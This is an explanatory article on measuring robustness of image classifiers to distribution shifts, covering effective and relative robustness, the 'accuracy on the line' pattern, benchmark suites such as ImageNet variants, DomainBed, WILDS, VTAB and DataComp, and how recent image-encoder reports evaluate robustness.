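# How robustness gains transfer across image classification tasks, and what averages over benchmark suites conceal

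## What is a robustness gain, and how is it told apart from a gain in accuracy?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "tabby cat". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Developers train a network by adjusting its internal weights until its answers match the labels on a large set of pictures. They then measure its accuracy, the share of new pictures that it labels correctly. The best-known collection of labelled pictures is ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. Researchers use it to compare new models and to train networks that are later adapted to other tasks.

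Image classifiers are usually tested on held-out images from the same source as their training images, which measures in-distribution (ID) accuracy. In practice, the images they must classify tend to come from elsewhere, such as a hospital's new scanner or a wildlife camera in a different valley. Researchers call such a difference between training and test images a distribution shift. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on images that have the same labels but come from a different source or have been altered. It is usually lower than ID accuracy.

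*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides distribution shifts by whether the images have been modified. A natural shift consists of unmodified images collected in another way, place or style. One example is ImageNetV2, a new test set built by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure. A synthetic shift consists of existing images altered with, for instance, noise, blur or simulated fog. Adversarial examples are also synthetic, but an attacker computes each one by searching for a tiny change to the pixels that makes a particular model fail.

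Developers also prepare models for a task in different ways. In pretraining, they train a network on a large general dataset (the upstream task) before applying it to the task they care about (the downstream task). Fine-tuning continues training the network's weights on the downstream task. A linear probe freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a linear classifier on the features they produce. Zero-shot classification uses no training on the downstream task. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced the standard example, CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with their captions. To classify an image, CLIP encodes the image and a short text for each class ("a photo of a dog"), then chooses the class whose text encoding is most similar to the image's.

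A robustness intervention is any change to data, training or architecture that is meant to raise OOD accuracy. Developers may add distorted copies of the training images (data augmentation), train on adversarial examples (adversarial training), or gather more varied data. It is hard to tell whether an intervention has worked.

### Why OOD accuracy alone misleads

Taori and colleagues give an example in which Model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while Model B scores 90% and 76%. Model B's OOD accuracy is one point higher, but its higher standard accuracy alone could account for that. Its accuracy also falls 14 points under the shift, compared with five for Model A, so it seems odd to call Model B the more robust of the two.

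Before 2020, researchers typically argued for an intervention by showing that it raised the score on some robustness test set. Taori and colleagues found that in many cases a higher score on the ordinary test set was enough to explain the rise. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is therefore a confounder when measuring robustness gains.

Comparing the sizes of the drops is tempting but doesn't fix it. A program that guesses at random among 1,000 classes loses nothing under any shift, because it had nothing to lose. What one wants to know is how a model does under the shift compared with ordinary models that are equally good on the standard test. That is effective robustness:

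ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the ID accuracy of model f, acc₂(f) is its OOD accuracy, and β(x) is the OOD accuracy expected of an ordinary model with ID accuracy x. A model with no special robustness has ρ near zero, however accurate it is.

### Fitting the baseline

Everything then hangs on β. Taori and colleagues estimated it from 78 "standard" models, which had no training data beyond the usual ImageNet set and no design feature aimed at robustness. Each model gives one point on a plot of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy. They rescaled both accuracies, fitted a straight line through the points by linear regression, and used that line as the predictor. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the result out as

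β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b), with logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)),

where expit is the inverse of logit, and the regression supplies the slope w and the intercept b.

Researchers rescale accuracy because it can't go below 0% or above 100%, and a straight line in raw percentages would eventually predict more than 100%. The same gain in percentage points can also remove very different shares of the errors. Going from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of them. The logit, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, stretches out both ends of the scale. Some researchers instead use the probit, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which has a very similar shape. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that either one gives much straighter trends than raw accuracy.

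To see how this works on Models A and B, take an illustrative line with slope 1 and intercept −0.6:

logit(acc₂) = logit(acc₁) − 0.6

The shift multiplies every ordinary model's odds of a right answer by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. A model with 80% ID accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to about 2.2 to 1, or 68.7% accuracy. A model with 90% ID accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to about 4.9 to 1, or 83.2% accuracy.

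| | ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Actual OOD accuracy | ρ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 68.7% | 75% | +6.3 |
| Model B | 90% | 83.2% | 76% | −7.2 |

The ranking therefore reverses by a wide margin. Model B scores below the 83.2% that an ordinary network with the same ID accuracy would have reached on the shifted images.

The line is made up, but it is close to a real one. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fitted a line to ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2 and got a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309 on the probit scale. Their line also predicts about 68.7% for a model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet. At 90% it predicts about 81.7%, so Model B would fall short by 5.7 points instead of 7.2.

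The example also shows why comparing drops in accuracy is misleading. On the illustrative line, an ordinary model loses 11.3 points if it starts at 80% but only 6.8 if it starts at 90%, so a nine-point drop is better than expected at 80% and worse than expected at 90%. A model that lost no accuracy to the shift would have a ρ equal to the expected loss at its starting accuracy. Two points of effective robustness therefore close a larger share of the gap for a model that starts at 90% than for one that starts at 80%.

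ρ compares a model with a particular set of baseline models, which do not themselves sit exactly on the line fitted to them. In the ImageNetV2 results of Taori and colleagues, two standard networks with no robustness intervention, EfficientNet-B0 and BN-Inception, have ρ values of −0.79 and +1.0 points. A reported gain of half a point on that test set is therefore hard to distinguish from this scatter. Shi and colleagues showed that when the models being compared were trained on different data, even the sign of the difference can depend on which ID test set is on the horizontal axis.

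### Why one number is not enough

A positive ρ does not make an intervention worth using. The intervention could lower both accuracies and still leave the model above the line, because the line falls too. Taori and colleagues therefore pair ρ with relative robustness, which compares a model f′ with the model f that it came from:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

The two quantities can differ. Suppose a developer starts from an ordinary model with 80% ID and 68.7% OOD accuracy and swaps in a better architecture, which raises these to 90% and 83.2%. Then τ is +14.5 points and ρ is zero. The improvement is real, but it is a gain in accuracy, because the model has moved along the line. If the developer then applies an intervention to the 90% model that produces Model A, with 80% ID and 75% OOD accuracy, ρ is +6.3 and τ is −8.2. Model A is more robust than its ID accuracy would suggest, but it is less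 accurate on the shifted images than the model it replaced. Both values would be +6.3 only if an intervention raised the original 80% model to 75% OOD accuracy without changing its ID accuracy.

Adversarial training has produced positive ρ with negative τ in practice. One test in the 2020 study, ImageNet-Vid-Robust, checks whether a classifier that is right on a video frame stays right on the nearly identical frames around it. Adversarially trained models had an average ρ of +6.7 points on this test. Among variants of the common ResNet-50 network, the average ρ was +4.3 but the average τ was −8.5, so the untreated network was still the better choice for the shifted frames. This is why Taori and colleagues require a useful intervention to have both positive ρ and positive τ.

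ρ is a property of a model, whereas τ is a property of a change to a model. If the starting model is already above the line, the finished model can have a positive ρ that the intervention did not create and may even have reduced. For example, fitting a linear probe to CLIP on ImageNet's training images raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* equates that gain to roughly three years of progress in the field, but CLIP's average accuracy over seven natural shifts fell slightly. Zero-shot CLIP had been far above the line for ImageNet models, and the probe removed most of that advantage but still left the model above the line.

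*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares ordinary classifiers with generative ones, which classify by modelling what the images of each class look like. The generative models had higher out-of-distribution (OOD) or worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst) on all five datasets, but only some of these gains count as effective robustness. On some datasets, the generative models were further up the same trend line relating in-distribution (ID) to OOD accuracy, which is a gain in accuracy but not in effective robustness. On others, they were effectively more robust, because they had higher OOD accuracy than ordinary classifiers at any given ID accuracy, even though their own ID accuracy was no better or was worse.

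### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness makes sense only if ordinary models fall along a line, and it is a little surprising that they so often do. Miller and colleagues called this pattern accuracy on the line, meaning that ID and OOD accuracy, suitably rescaled, rise together along a straight line across models. They trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy. For 162 classifiers of satellite images, tested on later years and scored on their worst region, it accounted for 98.4%.

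On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, models as different as nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and deep networks fell on the same line. Training for longer, using more of the same data or changing the model's size moved a model along the line but not above it. Most ordinary ways to improve a classifier therefore raise OOD accuracy as a by-product, but a positive ρ is hard to get.

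Miller and colleagues also offer a toy model in which the line follows from geometry. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with spread σ. A linear classifier whose weights form a unit vector θ is right with probability Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the probit of its accuracy is θ·μ/σ. The distribution shift multiplies the centre μ by a, moves it a distance m in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by c. The probit of the new accuracy is then a/c times the old one, plus an error term m(θ·Δ)/(cσ). In high dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction fixed beforehand, so the error term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d and all linear classifiers end up close to a single line with slope a/c.

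The derivation assumes that the classifier is independent of Δ. This assumption fails when an adversary picks Δ after inspecting the classifier, and adversarial accuracy does vary widely between classifiers with the same ID accuracy. It also fails when pretraining data carry information about the shift, but this helps the classifier and is one way effective robustness could arise. Real photographs are not Gaussian, and Miller and colleagues present the Gaussian model only as a candidate explanation.

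Accuracy on the line does not always hold. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, Miller and colleagues found models with 95% ID accuracy whose OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted on the same dataset explained only 26% of the variation. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, examined 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets and saw a clear line in only some of them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that even a clean line can be an artefact of pooling unlike images. Where the points do not follow a line, β predicts very little, so subtracting it from a model's OOD accuracy to get effective robustness gives a number with little meaning.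 Relative robustness needs no baseline, so it can still be used in such cases.

### What "transfer" can mean

Researchers say that robustness "transfers" in at least three situations, which are easy to confuse because they share a name and often involve the same models.

The narrowest kind of transfer is to another test set with the same classes. Only the images change, not the model. For example, a network that is robust to blur on ImageNet is tested on ImageNetV2 or on sketches of the same objects. In 2020, Taori and colleagues reported little or no transfer of this kind from synthetic to natural shifts.

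Transfer can also mean that a model stays robust after it has been adapted to a new task. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) took networks that had been made robust to noise and blur on ImageNet, adapted them to other tasks such as object detection, and applied the same corruptions there. The adapted model inherits some or all of the network's weights. Whether the developer freezes these weights or trains them further matters, because further training can overwrite the features that made the network robust. Since a pretrained network has learned from two sources of data, "in-distribution" could refer to either. Miller and colleagues use it to mean the training data of the downstream task, regardless of what the network learned from before.

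Finally, a training method can transfer even if every model trained with it upstream loses its robustness during fine-tuning. A developer takes a recipe that worked on ImageNet, such as a form of data augmentation, applies it again while training for a different task, and evaluates the result on that task's own ID and OOD test sets. Good results on every variant of ImageNet don't guarantee that the recipe will help on the new task. Wenzel and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a large scale, fine-tuning more than 31,000 networks across ten tasks with different architectures and augmentation methods.

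All three differ from the transfer of plain accuracy, which researchers have studied separately. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) evaluated ImageNet-pretrained models with ImageNet accuracies between 57% and 83% on six practical datasets, including camera-trap and satellite images. On several of these datasets, higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently lead to better results. On some tasks, data augmentation helped even where a better architecture had not.

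## Which collections of test sets do researchers use?

To find out whether robustness transfers to a new task, researchers need both in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) test images for that task. Many popular collections cover a long list of tasks but supply only one ID test set for each. A high average on such a collection means that a model classifies many kinds of images well, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy the model loses when the images for any one task change.

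| Collection | Tasks | Classes | Kind of shift | Official aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1 | 1,000 | Natural: repeated collection | Accuracy |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1 | 1,000 | Natural: drawings | Accuracy |
| ImageNet-R | 1 | 200 | Natural: paintings, toys and other renditions | Accuracy |
| ImageNet-A | 1 | 200 | Natural: photographs that defeated earlier models | Accuracy |
| ObjectNet | 1 | 313, of which 113 match ImageNet | Natural: odd angles, poses and backgrounds | Accuracy on the matching classes |
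| ImageNet-C | 1 | 1,000 | Synthetic: 15 corruptions at five severities | Mean corruption error |
| DomainBed | 7 | 2 to 345 | One held-out domain at a time; five natural tasks, two synthetic | Mean over domains, then over tasks |
| WILDS | 10, of which 4 are image classification | 2 to 1,139 | Natural: new hospitals, cameras, regions or lab batches | None; one metric per task |
| VTAB | 19 | 2 to 397 | None within a task | Mean accuracy |
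| DataComp | 38, of which 35 are classification | 2 to 1,000 | ImageNet shifts and a few others; none for most tasks | Plain mean of each task's own metric |

### ImageNet and its variants

The best-known robustness tests reuse ImageNet's class labels, so a researcher can run any ImageNet classifier on the test images without further training and compare its accuracy there with its accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

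ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection procedure and has 10,000 photographs covering all 1,000 classes. It is the mildest of these shifts because nobody changed anything on purpose. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 black-and-white drawings of each class. The other natural variants cover fewer classes (*Finetune Like You Pretrain*, 2026). ImageNet-R (R for renditions) has 30,000 pictures showing 200 classes in forms such as paintings, embroidery and toys. ImageNet-A has 7,500 unmodified photographs, also of 200 classes, which its builders kept because standard models got them wrong. ObjectNet has about 50,000 photographs of objects in unusual poses, from odd camera angles and against varied backgrounds. Only 113 of its 313 classes match ImageNet's, so researchers test ImageNet classifiers only on those.

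ImageNet-A is unusual in that its images were selected because earlier networks misclassified them. A network similar to those used for the filtering is bound to score badly, partly because of this selection.

ImageNet-C is the standard synthetic test. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it in 2019 by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images: three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four of blur (defocus, glass, motion and zoom), four weather and lighting effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 altered copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. The official score is an average error, scaled by the errors of AlexNet, an older network.

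Because a program makes the corruptions, researchers can apply them to any images, as Yamada and Otani did for their downstream tasks. The same method produced CIFAR-10-C, which is still in use. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) fits linear probes to clean CIFAR-10 images and tests them on 15 corrupted versions. Researchers can't apply the natural shifts in ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet to other images in this way. To test a natural shift on bird species, for example, someone has to collect more photographs of birds.

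Pixel noise and JPEG artefacts only roughly approximate outdoor conditions. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tried to get closer by using an image generator to produce ImageNet classes under 14 style and weather shifts, again at five severities. They trained small additions to the generator's weights that control the strength of each shift, so the same scene can range from light snowfall to an object buried in snow. The ranking of more than 40 classifiers changed with both the type and the severity of the shift. However, generated images differ from ImageNet even before a shift is added. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified only 68% of the original generator's images correctly without added snow or fog, and 74% after the team tuned the generator to resemble ImageNet.

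*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that ObjectNet and the ImageNet variants have no training data of their own. These test sets can therefore show whether a classifier that is robust on one set of images of school buses and tabby cats is also robust on another, but not whether the same network, or the training recipe that produced it, would be robust on satellite images.

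### Suites that pair each task with its own shift

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a suite of seven tasks. Each task's images are divided into domains, which are subsets that differ in source or style. Terra Incognita, for example, has 24,788 wildlife photographs in ten classes, taken by camera traps at four locations. Researchers train a model on three locations, test it on the fourth, and repeat this until each location has been the test set.

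In three of the other tasks, the domains differ in style. PACS has 9,991 images in seven classes, divided into art, cartoons, photos and sketches. Office-Home has 15,588 images in 65 classes and four styles, and DomainNet has 586,575 images in 345 classes and six styles, from clip art to quick doodles. VLCS takes five classes from four older photograph collections. The last two tasks are synthetic and use handwritten digits. Rotated MNIST rotates the digits by up to 75 degrees. Colored MNIST colours them red or blue, and how well colour predicts the label varies by domain, so a model that has learned to rely on colour does poorly when the domain changes.

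The seven tasks give 31 choices of held-out domain. For each one, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random training settings per method, and they repeated the entire study three times, for a total of 45,900 networks. They kept back 20% of the images from every training domain. Accuracy on those images is ID accuracy, so DomainBed has the data needed to calculate effective robustness. Its official score, however, uses only accuracy on the held-out domains, averaged within each task and then across the seven tasks. In 2020, training with no special method averaged 67.0%, with 98.0% on Rotated MNIST and 41.2% on DomainNet.

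For its five photographic and artistic tasks, DomainBed fine-tunes a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Researchers can start from a more robust network to see whether its robustness survives fine-tuning, or keep the same network and change the training method. In both cases, they can measure the effect on each task's shifted test set.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubted that these were the right datasets. They observed that someone who needed to classify cartoons would simply label some, and they suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic problem.

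WILDS, released a few months later, is a collection of such problems. It has ten datasets, but only four of them are image classification:

- iWildCam asks for one of 182 animal labels on pictures from camera traps that the model has never seen.
- Camelyon17 asks whether a tissue sample from a new hospital contains tumour.
- FMoW asks which of 62 kinds of building or land use appears in a satellite image from a later year.
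- RxRx1 asks which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell culture received, using images from new laboratory batches.

The rest of WILDS covers tasks other than image classification. Yu and colleagues mention detecting wheat heads, predicting wealth from satellite images, and detecting toxic comments. A paper can therefore report results on WILDS without testing image classification.

WILDS has no official overall average, and each dataset keeps a metric that suits it. For iWildCam this is macro F1, which counts a rare species as much as a common one, and for FMoW it is accuracy in the region of the world where the model does worst. This makes it awkward to rank models on WILDS as a whole, but readers can see a bad result on tissue slides even when the result on animals is good.

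Both suites can test whether a training method carries over from task to task, which the ImageNet variants can't. However, the task and the kind of shift change together from one dataset to the next. Yu and colleagues note that most visual datasets contain only one kind of shift. If a method helps on Camelyon17 but not on FMoW, the reason could be the type of image (medical or satellite) or the type of shift (a change of equipment or the passage of time), and results on these two datasets can't show which one it is.

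### Suites that only add tasks

The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), which Google researchers released in 2019, has 19 tasks in three groups. Seven use ordinary photographs, such as those of pets, flowers and street numbers. Four use satellite or medical images. The other eight, called structured tasks, require the model to judge the layout of a scene, such as how many objects it contains or how far away the nearest car is. In the usual version, a researcher adapts a pretrained model to each task with 1,000 labelled images, tests it on held-out images from the same dataset, and averages the 19 accuracies.

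All 19 of those numbers are ID accuracies. VTAB is a good test of whether a pretrained network's plain accuracy transfers to many tasks. But a model could fail completely on tissue slides from a second hospital without lowering its VTAB score, because VTAB contains no such slides.

The structured tasks also suit some models badly. Web captions seldom mention the distance to the nearest car, so an image-text model has little chance of learning to estimate it. Researchers still use VTAB with such models. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, 2026) compares CLIP models on 40 datasets, including all 19 VTAB tasks, using zero-shot tests, linear probes or both.

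*DATACOMP* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) includes a suite of 38 tasks designed to compare training data, which researchers now commonly use to evaluate image-text models. Participants choose image-caption pairs from a pool of up to 12.8 billion. A fixed program trains a CLIP model on their choice and then tests it zero-shot. To keep test images out of training, Gadre and colleagues removed near-duplicates of them, about 3% of the 16.8 billion images they had downloaded.

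The suite's listed sources are 22 sets from the CLIP paper, six ImageNet shifts, 13 sets from VTAB and three from WILDS. The six shifts are the five natural variants described above and a small set called ImageNet-O. Two further sets, Dollar Street and GeoDE, test whether a model recognises everyday objects from homes of different incomes and from different parts of the world. These counts add up to 46, but the suite has only 35 classification tasks because 11 of the 13 VTAB sets were already on the CLIP list. Three retrieval tasks, in which the model matches images with texts, bring the total to 38.

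The aggregate score is the unweighted mean of 38 task scores, even though the tasks use different metrics, such as accuracy on ImageNet, macro F1 on iWildCam and worst-income accuracy on Dollar Street.

Most of the average measures breadth rather than robustness, because 23 of the 35 classification tasks are ordinary single test sets such as Food-101 and Stanford Cars. Robustness can be measured by comparing a model's scores on ImageNet and its six distribution shifts. Dollar Street and GeoDE test whether a model does worse on some subgroups within a task.

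Even the three WILDS sets lose much of their purpose in DataComp. For Camelyon17, WILDS trains a model on tissue slides from some hospitals and tests it on slides from another to measure the drop in accuracy. DataComp's models train on none of the hospitals, so there is no ID accuracy to compare with, and the score is just zero-shot accuracy, which was close to chance for every model. The same was true of PatchCamelyon (also tissue slides), two tasks with computer-drawn objects and one on distances between vehicles. Gadre and colleagues tried averaging only the other 33 tasks, saw no substantial change in their conclusions, and kept all 38.

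Researchers still use the suite. *NeuCLIP* (2025) uses it to evaluate a new way of training CLIP models, and *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) uses it to evaluate a new way of filtering data. The data pool is shrinking, though, because DataComp distributes web addresses and leaves the downloading to participants. For the smallest version of the contest, the 2026 paper reports retrieving only 11.49 million of 12.8 million pairs, so newcomers have about a tenth less data than earlier participants had.

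An "average over 38 datasets" can refer to different datasets in different papers. *SuperCLIP* (2025) also reports results on 38 datasets, but they come from LAION's CLIP Benchmark, which has no retrieval tasks and includes several of the VTAB tasks that DataComp left out.

### What reports on new image encoders use

Developers now release most new vision models as image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other software to use. Many readers find robustness scores in the reports that accompany these models. Three recent reports, all from Meta, use much the same tests. *Perception Encoder* (2025) gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and on eight finer-grained tasks such as identifying aircraft models and pet breeds. *MoE-ViE* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) omits ImageNet-Sketch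 and uses five of the eight finer-grained tasks. *DINOv3* (2025) uses linear probes and adds ImageNet-C. None of the three includes DomainBed or WILDS in its main classification results, so those results measure robustness only on ImageNet's classes. The other tasks measure only how well an encoder handles a range of subjects.

The leading zero-shot scores, in per cent, compare as follows with those of CoCa, a Google model from 2022:

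| Encoder | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCa (2022) | 86.3 | 80.7 | 96.5 | 77.6 | 90.2 | 82.7 |
| SigLIP 2, largest (2025) | 85.0 | 79.8 | 96.6 | 77.4 | 90.5 | 88.0 |
| Perception Encoder, largest (2025) | 85.4 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 76.5 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| MoE-ViE, largest (2026) | 85.1 | 80.0 | 96.2 | – | 93.2 | 87.0 |

On four of the six test sets, the top score has hardly moved in four years. This may be partly because CoCa had an advantage. According to *Perception Encoder*, the private Google dataset used to train CoCa may have been tuned for ImageNet. Scores are still improving on the other two test sets, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. When Meta's team added video to Perception Encoder's training, accuracy rose by 0.2 points on ImageNet and not at all on ImageNet-V2, but by 1.4 points on ImageNet-A and about one point on ObjectNet.

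ImageNet-R looks close to saturated for large encoders, and ImageNet-A is approaching saturation. MoE-ViE leads Perception Encoder on ImageNet-A by 0.6 points, or 45 photographs. ImageNet-A still separates small encoders from large ones, since the smallest MoE-ViE reaches only 68.0%. Scores on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch have stalled around 80% and 77%, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether the misclassified images are too hard for these models or have labels that no model could match.

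Accuracy is closer to 100% on the small, older datasets. Linear probes on DINOv3 reach 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.7% on Oxford Flowers. *DINOv3* reports that seven leading encoders average between 92.6% and 94.5% across 12 such datasets. The same encoders range from 82.7% to 89.8% on iNaturalist 2021, a large collection of plant and animal species, so it is still useful for comparing encoders when the small datasets no longer are.

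Researchers use a suite of 11 datasets to test few-shot adaptation, in which a model gets only a handful of labelled images per class. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the medium-sized Perception Encoder matches the best published adaptation methods without any labelled images. Those methods mostly used older CLIP encoders, so changing the encoder could produce much of what looks like progress in adaptation on this suite.

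Average scores from different reports may not be comparable because they can cover different test sets. *Perception Encoder* reports an average of 86.6% for its largest model on general classification, while Zhang and colleagues report 88.6% for the same model because they left out ImageNet-Sketch, its worst test set. Both averages also include ordinary ImageNet accuracy, so neither measures only robustness.

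The evaluation protocol matters at least as much as the choice of test sets. In *DINOv3*, a linear probe on the largest Perception Encoder scores 89.3% on ImageNet and 80.2% on ObjectNet. The same model's zero-shot scores are 85.4% and 88.2%. Some of the ObjectNet gap may come from differences in how the two teams ran the test, but the original CLIP results would also lead us to expect a lower score from the linear probe. Zero-shot scores also depend on the wording of the class descriptions. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* describes each class as "a sketch of" the object when testing on ImageNet-Sketch, which gives the model a description of the shift.

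The choice of test sets can also change which encoder looks most robust. DINOv3 has the lowest error on ImageNet-C, at 19.6, compared with 22.7 for Perception Encoder and 30.0 for SigLIP 2, but SigLIP 2 is slightly ahead of DINOv3 on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. *Perception Encoder* and *MoE-ViE* leave ImageNet-C out of their main comparisons, so those comparisons don't show SigLIP 2's high error on it.

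Some newer work has moved away from these tests. To measure overall image understanding, *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) reports accuracy on ordinary ImageNet but on none of its shifted variants. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) connects encoders to language models and ranks the combinations by how well they answer questions about pictures and write captions. Versions of SigLIP 2 take the top five places. The largest Perception Encoder has the best zero-shot classification average of the encoders mentioned earlier, but its highest place in this ranking is 14th.

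## Do gains on one ImageNet test set carry over to the others?

A gain on one test set tends to carry over to another when both differ from ordinary ImageNet photographs in similar ways, and often disappears otherwise. Much of the evidence comes from a 2020 study by Taori and colleagues, who ran 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions and collected about a billion predictions. They counted 78 standard models, 86 with an explicit robustness intervention and 30 trained on far more data than the usual ImageNet set, though these counts add up to 194 rather than 204.

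The study covered seven natural shifts. Four are datasets collected differently from ImageNet: ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, and single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Two others use the same videos but count an answer as correct only if the model also classifies the neighbouring frames correctly. The last is ImageNet-A.

### How much robustness did the interventions add?

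On ImageNet-V2, the line fitted to the standard models explained almost all the variation in their rescaled OOD accuracy (r² = 1.00). The fit was nearly as good on ObjectNet and on the single frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust (r² = 0.95 for both). It was weaker on YTBB-Robust (r² = 0.83), whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

Most of the robust models lay close to the same lines. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, which gets 76% on ImageNet, the main exceptions were models trained on more data, and even their effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was only one or two points:

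- A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had +2.1 points.
- The best of several ResNeXt networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had about +1.5.
- EfficientNet-L2, trained with 300 million pictures from a private Google collection, had +1.1.

EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, where the line predicted a loss of 8.6. Training on hundreds of millions of extra pictures therefore closed about an eighth of the gap. People classify the two test sets about equally well, so a model could in principle close the whole gap.

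More data did not always help, either. A ResNet-101 trained on the same Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, and five networks pretrained on the full ImageNet collection of about 21,000 classes ranged from −0.31 to −1.35. Taori and colleagues also trained on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet's images, or on as few as 125 of its classes. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 didn't change. The number of images alone therefore seems to matter little, at least up to the size of ImageNet. The team suspected that the variety or quality of the labels mattered. Zero-shot CLIP, which appeared a year later and was far above the line, had learned from captions instead of a fixed list of labels.

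### Do synthetic tests predict natural robustness?

Robustness gains on synthetic test sets don't reliably carry over to natural ones, although researchers would like them to because synthetic sets are much easier to make. Taori and colleagues compared all the non-standard models' robustness to synthetic shifts with their effective robustness to natural ones. On ImageNet-V2, the correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. For corruptions, it was −0.01 on ObjectNet but higher on the single video frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust (0.61) and YTBB-Robust (0.52).

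An average over many corruptions could hide a few useful ones, so the team also checked each corruption separately. None predicted robustness to all the natural shifts. Brightness was among the best predictors, with a correlation of 0.56 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.48 on ObjectNet. But training on images with altered brightness made little difference. A ResNet-50 trained this way had an effective robustness of −0.28 points on ImageNet-V2, against −0.36 for a comparable network with ordinary training. Even among the synthetic shifts, networks trained on one corruption were mostly robust to that corruption alone.

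Adversarial training had its clearest success on neighbouring video frames. Accuracy under attack had a correlation of 0.84 with effective robustness on the ImageNet-Vid-Robust version of this test and 0.70 on the YTBB-Robust version. This makes sense because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small pixel changes, and neighbouring frames differ only slightly. However, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 variants were on average 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet-Vid-Robust than the untreated network. On YTBB-Robust they lost only 0.7 points, and adversarially trained models as a whole averaged +4.9 points of effective robustness. Among the models trained on more data, only EfficientNet-L2, which had learned partly from labels assigned by another network, combined high accuracy with substantial effective robustness on both tests (+2.4 and +7.4).

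A few simple augmentations helped on one natural shift. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images gained 6.3 points on the single frames of YTBB-Robust, with an effective robustness of +5.4. On ImageNet-V2, the same network's effective robustness was slightly negative. Taori and colleagues left the reason open, but the YTBB-Robust frames come from YouTube, where videos are heavily compressed, so the training images may have looked more like the test images.

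### The bend in the ImageNet-A curve

Accuracy on ImageNet-A rises nonlinearly with accuracy on ImageNet. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, which is chance for 200 classes. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each further point on ImageNet brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

The bend comes from adversarial filtering, in which the test set's builders keep only photographs that an existing model, here a ResNet-50, misclassified. A weaker network tends to fail on the same photographs, and the filter has already removed the ones it could have classified. A stronger network makes different mistakes, so it quickly gains accuracy on photographs that seemed hard only because the ResNet-50 missed them.

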